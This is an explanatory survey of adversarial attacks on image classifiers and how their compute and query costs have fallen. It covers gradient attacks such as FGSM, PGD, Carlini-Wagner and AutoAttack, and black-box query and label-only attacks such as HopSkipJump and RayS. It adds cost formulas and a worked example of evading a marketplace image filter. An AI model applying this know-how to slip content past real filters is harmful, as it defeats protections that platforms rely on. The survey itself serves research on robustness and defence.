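# How the practical cost of adversarial attacks on machine learning models has changed

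## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker has to pay for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while its meaning to a person, or its function, stays the same. The model is usually a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign each new input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or the thousand kinds of object in the ImageNet collection of photographs. Researchers had fooled spam filters by 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found ways to compute such alterations automatically, and one of them showed that very small alterations could fool deep neural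 networks for image recognition.

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is an ordinary photograph. The other has a small, precise perturbation added, and a neural network classifies it as a yield sign. A car that relied on this network alone, with no map of known stop signs, might not stop. Painting a yield symbol over the sign would not make an adversarial example, because "yield" would then be the right answer. The attacker must leave the true class unchanged. For malware, this means the altered file must still run and still do its harm.

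For images the usual rule is a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make. With x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, the commonest version caps the change in every pixel value separately:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A budget of 8/255 means that every pixel value may change, but none by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This limits the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes it alongside two other distances, L0, which counts the pixels that change, and L2, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The choice of distance matters because a sticker on a sign, which changes a few pixels by a lot, can be small in L0 and very large in L∞.

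Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field has no standard definition of it. He prefers one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. He considers the study of small perturbations a tool for basic research and a poor model of real security problems. For tables of data, where a distance between pixels has no meaning, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) replaces the distance with a cost that can be in dollars. An ordinary ε limits how far the finished input may differ from the original, not how much the attacker spends, so staying within a tiny ε can be very expensive or almost free.

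### Goals and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, which is often what a real intruder needs. Someone trying to get into a locked building through face recognition, for example, must be mistaken for a person with access. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, so they also tested an attack that aims for the class the model rates least likely. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which an attack meets its goal within its budget.

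The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the goal. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how much and in which direction the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. A black-box attacker can at most send the target inputs, called queries, and see its outputs. In a score-based attack, the output includes the model's confidence in its answers, while in a label-only attack it is only the final decision. Some attackers cannot query the target at all while they prepare, so they attack a substitute model of their own and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

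The literature uses "black-box" and "white-box" loosely. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences. Some used "black-box" for attackers with no knowledge of the model and no related data, while others used it for attackers who already had trained models for the same task. Vassilev and colleagues count an attack as white-box only if the attacker also knows the training data, which many authors do not require. Readers can therefore learn little from the low cost of a black-box attack unless they know what the attacker started with.

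### The items on the bill

Researchers have mostly classified attackers by what they know. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that cryptography commonly classifies them by computing power instead, and they expected the field to outgrow this preliminary measure. Knowledge indirectly affects the resources an attacker needs. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use computation instead of queries, while one who lacks them has to query the model or build a substitute. Stealing or buying the parameters also takes money and effort.

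Five items cover nearly everything an attacker pays for, and most have a part that falls due once and a part that recurs.

| Item | One-off cost | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Training a substitute model | Computing the perturbation |
| Queries | Probing the target to learn how it behaves | Searching for this particular perturbation |
| Being noticed | The defender learns the method and blocks it | Throttling, a lost account, legal risk |
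| Physical materials | Printer, camera, test objects | Paper, stickers, paint |
| Human labour | Studying the target, writing and testing code | Preparing, checking and placing the input |

Of the burdens on an attacker, the risk of being noticed is the easiest for research papers to leave out. A query that the target classifies as bad, called a flagged query, may trigger throttling, human review or a ban. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden image past a filter has to submit forbidden images while searching, so some queries are far riskier than others. A plain query count doesn't show this difference.

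Write F for all the one-off costs together and N for the number of inputs the attacker submits over the life of the attack. Let k, q, d, m and h be the average cost per input of computation, queries, being noticed (the chance of a penalty times its size), materials and human labour. The total is then

C = F + N × (k + q + d + m + h)

If v is the sum in the brackets, the average cost per input is F/N + v. As N grows, F/N approaches zero and v stays constant.

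This split follows *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021), which models attacker and defender as players in a game, each with initial and ongoing costs. The attacker's initial costs are intelligence about the victim, theft of the model, data and computation for a substitute model, hardware, software and human capital. The ongoing costs are mainly the computation for each perturbation, plus any fee the target charges per prediction. The paper counts labour only as an initial cost, which fits an automated attack well enough but not a fraudster who retouches every picture by hand, which is why h is inside the brackets here.

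Reuse moves costs from the variable cost v into the fixed cost F. Once the attack code works, the attacker can use it on every later input. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to most images, so the attacker doesn't need a new search for each one. Goodfellow observes that a real attacker can also look for one input that causes a mistake and then send that same input every time. The search may be slow and expensive, but the attacker pays for it only once, and N is the number of times the input is used.

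### When an attack pays

Apruzzese and colleagues describe real attackers as working with a cost-benefit mindset: they try to evade a detector only if they think the benefits outweigh the costs. If p is the attack success rate against the real target and G is the gain from one success, an attack pays when

p × G > F/N + v

and when no other method, doing nothing included, leaves the attacker better off. The second condition is easy to forget, since experiments on adversarial examples rarely include the alternatives. The rule also reads differently before and after the attacker has built the tools. Beforehand F is a real obstacle. Afterwards that money is gone, and each further input is worth submitting as long as p × G exceeds v. Someone who downloads another person's finished code starts close to that position.

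An example with invented figures shows how the terms interact. A seller of counterfeit handbags wants photographs to pass a marketplace's image filter. Writing the attack takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, so F is $2,000. Each photograph then costs $0.01 for computation, $0.50 for 500 queries at $0.001 each, $1.00 for a one-in-twenty risk of losing a $20 account, and $1.00 for two minutes of work at $30 an hour. There are no materials to buy, so v is $2.51. The attack works on 60% of photographs and each success brings in $10, so the expected gain per photograph is $6.00 and the margin is $3.49. At that margin, the seller recovers the $2,000 with the 574th photograph.

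Suppose the seller could also crop the logo out by hand. This costs $1.50 per photograph in labour and risk, works 40% of the time, and needs no programming, so the margin is $2.50 from the first photograph on. The adversarial attack earns only 99 cents more per photograph, so it takes 2,021 photographs to become the better choice. If computation became free, that number would fall only to 2,001. If a ready-made tool cut F to $200 instead, it would fall to 203. A large drop in one cost may not change the decision if that cost was a small part of the total.

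The attacker's costs and gains also matter to the defender. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) define a company's exposure as the probability of an attack times what the attack would cost the company, and that probability depends largely on whether attacking is profitable.

Observers in the 2010s had several reasons to call adversarial attacks impractical. Finding a perturbation took heavy optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that the earliest method needed a lot of computation, although their concern was making enough examples to train on. The early gradient methods also required access to the model's internals, which most attackers of a commercial system cannot see. Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a perturbation tuned to exact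 pixel values might stop working when a camera captures it from varying distances and angles. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker often has easier ways to achieve the same goal.

### Why two published costs seldom compare

The difference between an old price and a new one usually reflects something besides progress in attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same one-step attack on several classifiers, using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a neural network 89.4%. After adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples to resist them, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. If every attempt costs the same, then with no change in the attack, each successful image costs about five times as much against the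 trained network as against the untrained one (89.4 divided by 17.9).

Budgets are also hard to compare because authors measure ε on different scales. In the same paper, an ε of 0.007 on ImageNet corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after the network has converted the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step would be about 0.004. Kurakin and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 255 and stop at an ε of 16, above which they no longer expected the change to look like slight noise. That limit is about 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of the 0.25 used on MNIST. The MNIST budget is defensible because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them, but a success rate on digits at 0.25 is a poor guide to the success rate on photographs at 0.063.

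What an attacker needs also depends on the target. A bare model on a researcher's own computer answers every query, while a commercial service may refuse queries or close the attacker's account. For a defended model, it also matters whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences that looked strong in their developers' tests and then fell to stronger attacks, so a defence may seem to take a lot of resources to break only because nobody has yet looked hard for an easier way.

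Two attackers with the same target and goal can rank in opposite order depending on whether their effort is measured in queries or time. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winners used the fewest queries of the four teams with perfect scores, but they spent far more time than the third-placed entrant, who worked alone and finished a month earlier.

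## Computing a perturbation when the model is known

Most of the computation in a white-box attack goes into passes through the network. A forward pass turns an image into a score for each class. A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse and gives the gradient. Attacks from different years can be compared by counting passes per image, because the count doesn't depend on hardware speed.

### From a long search to a single step

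Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as a search for the nearest image that the network gets wrong. For an image x with n pixel values, a classifier f and a chosen wrong class l, they wanted the smallest perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The second condition keeps every pixel within the range of a valid image. An exact solution is generally out of reach for a deep network, so they turned the condition on the class into a penalty:

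minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is small when the network is confident in class l, and the constant c sets the weight given to the perturbation's size. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that takes many steps and uses past gradients to choose each one. Then they searched for a value of c that gave a small perturbation and still produced class l. Each step needs at least one forward and one backward pass, and the whole search must be repeated for each image. For example, trying ten values of c with 100 steps each would take at least 2,000 passes per image. The method was slow, but it found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

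Goodfellow and colleagues gave up on finding the smallest perturbation. Their fast gradient sign method fixes ε in advance and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss the network was trained on, θ its parameters, y the correct class and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so nearly every pixel value moves up or down by ε. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed images when ε was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values.

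A linear classifier shows why such a crude step can work. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cat". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the score for a certain photograph be 3, which a logistic classifier converts to a 95% probability of "cat". The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, always by 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. One such change moves the score by about 0.00004. They all push the same way, though, and together they move it by

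150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The score drops from 3 to −2.9, and the probability of "cat" drops from 95% to 5%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. The shift from the attack grows with the number of pixels. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, the same attack would move the score by only 0.03 if the model's weights were the same size.

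Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that a network is less linear along the path from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version than along a path in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. This result undermines the explanation but doesn't change the attack's success rates. It also suggests that the gradient computed at the starting point may change before the step ends.

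### Many small steps

The remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues, who also tried their images on printed photographs, had used this idea in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

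L is the loss, α is the step length, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel changed by more than ε back to that limit. An attack of k steps takes 2k passes. To test whether repeated runs would find a higher loss, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together, with no outliers. An attacker who has run PGD to that plateau therefore gains little by running it again.

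Carlini and Wagner spent computation far more freely in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They returned to the search for the smallest perturbation, δ, but with a better penalty. For the version that measures size by L2 distance, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ, 0)

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it becomes a probability, and t is the class the attacker wants. The penalty reaches zero as soon as the target class has the top score, so from then on the search works only on making the perturbation smaller. The choice of penalty mattered a good deal. Among the seven they compared, the best gave perturbations about a third the size of the worst, and the worst was the loss that earlier work had most often recommended.

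Their comparison used 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each, or 400,000 passes per image. Much of this was for completeness, since 1,000 steps usually came close to the same result. An attacker who only needs a wrong answer can stop even sooner, because most of the passes go toward making the change less visible in an image that already fools the network. When *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) applied the attack to MNIST classifiers, all but two of the ordinary, full-precision networks had zero accuracy after 100 steps.

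By 2020 the difficulty was in setting up the attack correctly. PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss, and many developers had mistaken such failures for robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's scores.

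AutoAttack's first version of PGD runs for 100 steps, or 200 passes. The second targets nine wrong classes in turn, which takes 1,800 passes, and FAB does the same in at least another 1,800. Square Attack adds up to 5,000 forward passes. An image that withstands all four attacks therefore takes at least 8,800 passes, while other images take fewer because AutoAttack drops an image once an attack succeeds. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured the average number of passes per image for 13 defended models at the usual L∞ budgets. The averages ranged from 192, for a model that AutoAttack broke completely, to 6,691, for one that still classified 67.8% of images correctly.

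| Attack | Setting | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS (2013) | 10 values of c, 100 steps each (assumed) | 2,000 |
| Fast gradient sign (2014) | One step | 2 |
| PGD (2017) | 100 steps | 200 |
| Carlini-Wagner (2016), full | 20 values of c, 10,000 steps each | 400,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, shortened | 20 values of c, 1,000 steps each | 40,000 |
| AutoAttack (2020) | All four attacks, image resists | At least 8,800 |

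These rows don't show a trend in compute because the attacks have different goals. L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class, while the other three stay within a fixed ε and accept any wrong answer. Croce and Hein supply one comparison on the same network at the same ε. In 2019, Qin and colleagues had tested a CIFAR-10 defence with 180 restarts of a PGD variant at 200 steps each, or 72,000 passes for an image that resists. They reported that the model still classified 52.81% of test images correctly under attack, a measure called robust accuracy. AutoAttack reached 52.84% with roughly an eighth of the passes.

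These attacks cost little money. The estimates here use round figures, assuming that a rented GPU costs $2 an hour and completes 2,000 passes a second on a mid-sized ImageNet classifier, with backward passes as fast as forward ones. A 100-step PGD attack then takes a tenth of a second per image, so a dollar pays for 18,000 images. The full Carlini-Wagner search takes 200 seconds per image and costs 11 cents. On a network ten times slower, both attacks would cost ten times as much.

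The difference in cost mattered mainly to people who wanted millions of adversarial examples, most of whom were defenders, and would be barely noticeable to someone disguising one photograph. Making one adversarial example for each of a million training images would take more than 55,000 GPU-hours and cost about $111,000 with the full Carlini-Wagner search, but would take 17 minutes and cost 56 cents with the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training repeats this process many times, so it became practical on large image collections only with the cheap attacks.

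### One pattern for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern used on many images, so it needs only one search. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds the pattern with an algorithm that goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't yet fool the network on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to stay within the size limit. It goes through the set several times, until the pattern fools the network on a large enough share of the images. Attacking a new image then only requires adding the pattern to it, with no passes through the network.

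With 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation limit of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, the patterns changed six networks' answers on 77.8% to 93.7% of images not used in the search. Even 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, produced a pattern that worked on more than 30% of new images for one network. However, the altered images mostly end up in a few dominant classes, which the attacker has little power to choose. *CD-UAP* (2020) notes that earlier universal attacks also offered no control over which classes they affect, control that its own method was meant to provide.

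A universal pattern saves less computation than it seems to, because attacking each image separately already takes little. Suppose each correction to the pattern takes 200 passes and the algorithm goes through the 10,000 images five times. That is at most 10 million passes, which cost $2.78 at the prices assumed above. Running a 100-step PGD attack on each image costs less in total if the attacker has fewer than 50,000 images to alter. The better reason to use a universal pattern is that it can be applied without delay and without the model at hand, for example to a live video feed.

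Training on images with universal perturbations gave defenders little protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network for five more rounds on such images, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. It still changed the network's answer on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

### What adversarial training costs

Mądry and colleagues put the attack inside the training itself. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss small. Theirs makes the loss small on the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

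minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass per image, and a k-step attack adds k of each. Adversarial training therefore needs k + 1 times as many passes, which is twice as many for one step and 11 times as many for ten. The elevenfold increase is tolerable for a training run that costs $100 but prohibitive for one that costs $10 million. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, so each pass also takes more compute.

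The defender runs adversarial training once per model, whereas the attacker has to compute a perturbation for every image. Still, 100 epochs of ten-step adversarial training on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take 110 million passes, the same number as 550,000 PGD attacks of 100 steps each.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and Hein measured 87.14% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, at a time when the best undefended networks already reached about 95%. The defended network therefore made more than twice as many mistakes. The networks differ in design, so this gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the training. On MNIST digits, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one-step adversarial training reduced an enlarged network's error on unaltered images from 1.14% to 0.78%.

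The robustness that defenders get in return has improved steadily. Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the 2017 network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 reached 59.53%, and the two best of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 reached 67.8%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% for the one model tested in 2020 to 53.9% for the best of ten in 2026. The 2026 tests used 1,000 images per model, and stronger defences may exist among the models they didn't include. Even the best models in those tests misclassify about a third of CIFAR-10 images and nearly half of ImageNet images after changes that most people would struggle to see, counting the images they get wrong without any attack.

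### Dearer attacks and failed attacks

Some defences only make adversarial examples harder to find, without removing them. A common cause, often accidental, is a vanishing gradient. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing the model's decisions, and PGD began to succeed.

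Stopping an attack early can make a model look much more robust than it is. A model by Pang and colleagues still had 89.48% accuracy at 8/255 after the first 200 passes of AutoAttack, but the complete package reduced that to zero. At the prices assumed above, even the full 8,800 passes cost about a quarter of a cent, so the defence added almost nothing to the attacker's computing costs. Pass counts exclude any expert labour needed to work out why the standard attack fails against a new defence.

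Adversarial training produces the reverse pattern, with extra computation making little difference. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 test, by Carmon and colleagues, classified 89.69% of unaltered images correctly. The first 200 passes lowered this to 61.74%, and the rest of AutoAttack lowered it by only another 2.2 points.

Scionis and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of passes among several minimum-norm attacks. These attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, so one run measures robustness at every ε. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, but for a single ε. The 2026 method starts with no passes allocated and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack offers the largest improvement per added pass, as measured on 17 training models. It stops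 at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. For L∞, the 4,000-pass version gives 800 to one fast minimum-norm attack and 3,200 to two adapted versions of AutoAttack's PGD, including 1,800 for random restarts.

On 13 models not used in the allocation, the results depended on the distance. For L2, the 12,000-pass version did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 at the standard ε and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. For L∞, the distance that most attacks and defences have focused on, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models and was 0.2 points weaker on average. One of the two strongest CIFAR-10 models, by Cui and colleagues, kept a robust accuracy of 67.9% whether the attack used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. The method also requires computation that is easy to overlook, because every attack must first run on all the training models. It relies entirely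 on gradients, so it is unsuitable for defences that hide them.

An attack that fails at 12,000 passes might succeed with a million, or with a better method. Only a mathematical proof can rule that out, and such proofs exist for simple images. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model whose developers had proved that its accuracy cannot fall below 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 93.96%, so more computation could have lowered it by at most another 0.64 points.

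Robustness of this kind applies to one distance and one ε. The model by Cui and colleagues kept 67.8% accuracy against AutoAttack within an L∞ limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was only 10.3% when the sum of all the changes (the L1 distance) was limited to 12 instead. The attack also needed fewer passes, an average of 1,230 per image instead of 6,687.

The attacker's freedom to choose the image matters just as much. Against the model by Carmon and colleagues, a 200-pass attack works on about 31% of the images that the model would otherwise classify correctly. An attacker who can use any of several photographs therefore needs around 640 passes per success, which costs about a fiftieth of a cent. If the attacker must alter one particular photograph and the attack fails on it, even unlimited computation may not help without a larger ε.

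## Attacking a hidden model by querying it

An attacker who lacks the model's parameters can't run a backward pass, but can still change an image, submit it and see whether the output changes. With enough queries, the outputs can substitute for a gradient. Queries cost far more than passes on the attacker's own hardware. Commercial image services charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, according to Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. A dollar therefore buys at most 1,000 queries, compared with 3.6 million passes at the prices assumed above.

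### Gradients from confidence scores

The most direct method tests one pixel value at a time. The attacker submits the image with that value slightly raised, then with it slightly lowered, and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is a loss computed from the model's scores, eᵢ is a change to pixel value i alone, h is the size of that change, and gᵢ is the estimated gradient for that value. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to run the Carlini-Wagner search without access to the model's internals.

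The number of pixels makes this difficult. Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, each with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. At two queries per value, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. A search of 100 steps would take 53.6 million queries and cost between $54,000 and $80,000 at the 2023 prices.

Chen and colleagues' attack estimates the gradient for 128 randomly chosen pixel values at a time, instead of the full gradient, and changes those values together before moving on to another batch. It begins with a small noise image of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the whole picture, so it has only 3,072 values to search. When progress stalls, the attack switches to a finer noise image and uses most of its queries on the regions where the noise has already grown, usually near the main object.

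Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels together, in random directions:

∇F(x) ≈ (1/σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

F is the model's score for the class the attacker wants, each δᵢ is a random direction, σ sets how far to move along it, and n is the number of queries. The directions come in opposite pairs, so each pair measures the slope of F along one random line. The sum of the directions, each weighted by its score, points roughly along the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate and passed the sign of each estimate to PGD, which took a step as in a white-box attack.

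The linear classifier from the last section shows that even a rough estimate of the gradient can be enough. It has 150,528 weights of size 0.01, and the photograph starts with a score of 3 for "cat". With ε = 0.05 and a perfect gradient, the attacker could move the score by 75. An attacker who sees only the score and uses 11,550 queries for one random-direction estimate would get the right sign for only about 58% of the pixel values. But the surplus of right signs over wrong ones, added up across all the values, would still move the score by about 12, from 3 to −9. Around 750 queries would be enough to bring it to zero.

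Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 0.05. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of the images and took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of what the pixel-by-pixel method needs for one full gradient. They described their attack as 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not compare the two directly because Chen and colleagues had measured perturbations by L2 distance. Image size also affects the number of queries. Feng and colleagues report about 900 for the same kind of targeted attack on CIFAR-10, whose images have 87 times fewer values than Inception-v3's.

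Later attacks don't use the gradient at all. The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) picks a random vector from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds it to the image or subtracts it, depending on which helps. Its code takes fewer than 20 lines. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, places a square at random, shifts the pixels inside it by the full ε, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The squares shrink as the search continues. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, Feng and colleagues found that untargeted Square Attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average of 67 queries, about 50 of which were used to identify the target's type of defence.

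### When the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees confidence scores can tell whether a change to the image helped, even when the model's answer stays the same. With only the label, the attacker can't tell until the image crosses the decision boundary, where the answer changes. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image already across the boundary and move it toward the original.

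Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a count. They started from a picture of the target class, submitted 50 copies with slight random noise, and counted how many kept the target label. More copies keep the label when the image is farther from the boundary, so the count behaves like a score. The attack then estimates a gradient from these counts as before. Each estimate takes 50 counts of 50 queries each, or 2,500 queries. When the model returned the score of its top class, the targeted attack took a median of 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, it took a median of 2.7 million, or 54 times as many, and succeeded on 90% of 100 images.

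Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge had introduced the Boundary Attack shortly before, in December 2017. It starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary by repeatedly taking a small random step sideways and then a small step toward the original. If the model now gives the correct answer, the attack undoes the move and tries another. The method is simple and needs no gradient, but many of its steps achieve nothing. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original version needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably.

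OPT (2018) recast the attack as a search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original image. It measures the distance to the boundary in a given direction with a binary search, which tests the midpoint between a correctly classified and a misclassified image, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting interval. OPT repeats this search in many slightly different directions to estimate how the distance changes with direction.

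Sign-OPT (2019) and HopSkipJump (2020) replaced most of those binary searches with a single yes-or-no query. HopSkipJump first finds a point on the boundary by binary search. It then submits n points scattered closely around that one and combines the answers:

δ = (1/n) · Σ zᵢ · rᵢ

Each rᵢ is a random direction, and zᵢ is +1 if the model misclassifies the point in that direction and −1 otherwise. The sum δ points away from the region where the model classifies correctly. The attack takes a large step along δ, halves the step until the image is misclassified, and returns to the boundary for the next round. One answer gives less information than a measured distance but takes about a tenth as many queries.

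RayS (2020) exploits the L∞ limit by moving every pixel value by the same amount, so the attack only has to choose whether each value goes up or down. A direction is therefore a list of plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all the signs positive and flips them in large blocks, then in smaller and smaller ones. After each flip, it uses one query to check whether the image is still misclassified at the current distance. It runs a binary search to measure the improvement only if the image passes this check.

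Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced the newest of these attacks, DPAttack, in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. They noticed that earlier researchers had focused on the search and given little attention to the starting point. RayS, for example, starts by brightening the whole picture evenly. On ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, the median brightening needed to change the model's answer is 0.533 on the scale from 0 to 1.

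DPAttack computes its starting pattern from the image itself, without any queries. It cuts the image into small blocks and splits each one into coarse and fine components, using a transform also used in JPEG compression. It measures how much each component varies across the blocks, draws random noise that varies by the same amounts, converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs. The resulting patchy pattern changes ResNet-50's answer at a median distance of 0.069, which is close enough to a budget of 0.05 that the search usually has little left to do.

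From there the attack flips connected patches of the pattern, whereas RayS would cut across them. It also uses a shortcut from ADBA, an earlier refinement of RayS, to compare two candidate directions without measuring each distance exactly.

Liu and colleagues say the starting point is good because networks are most sensitive to the components that vary most in ordinary photographs. Their measurements only partly support this. In the brightness channel, where networks are most sensitive, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 for a vision transformer but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. The pattern still worked on ResNet-50, so something else must contribute.

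### How far the counts have fallen

All the models in this table classify ImageNet photographs. The fees are computed from the counts at $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Measured by | Model | Goal | Budget | Median queries | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, all scores (2018) | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Inception-v3 | Targeted | L∞ 0.05 | 11,550 | $12–17 |
| Random directions, top score only (2018) | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Inception-v3 | Targeted | L∞ 0.05 | 49,624 | $50–74 |
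| Random directions, label only (2018) | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Inception-v3 | Targeted | L∞ 0.05 | 2,700,000 | $2,700–4,050 |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L2 10 | 4,555 | $4.60–6.80 |
| OPT (2018) | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L2 10 | 9,731 | $9.70–14.60 |
| Sign-OPT (2019) | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L2 10 | 2,873 | $2.90–4.30 |
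| HopSkipJump (2020) | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L2 10 | 1,752 | $1.80–2.60 |
| HopSkipJump (2020) | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L∞ 8/255 | 3,591 | $3.60–5.40 |
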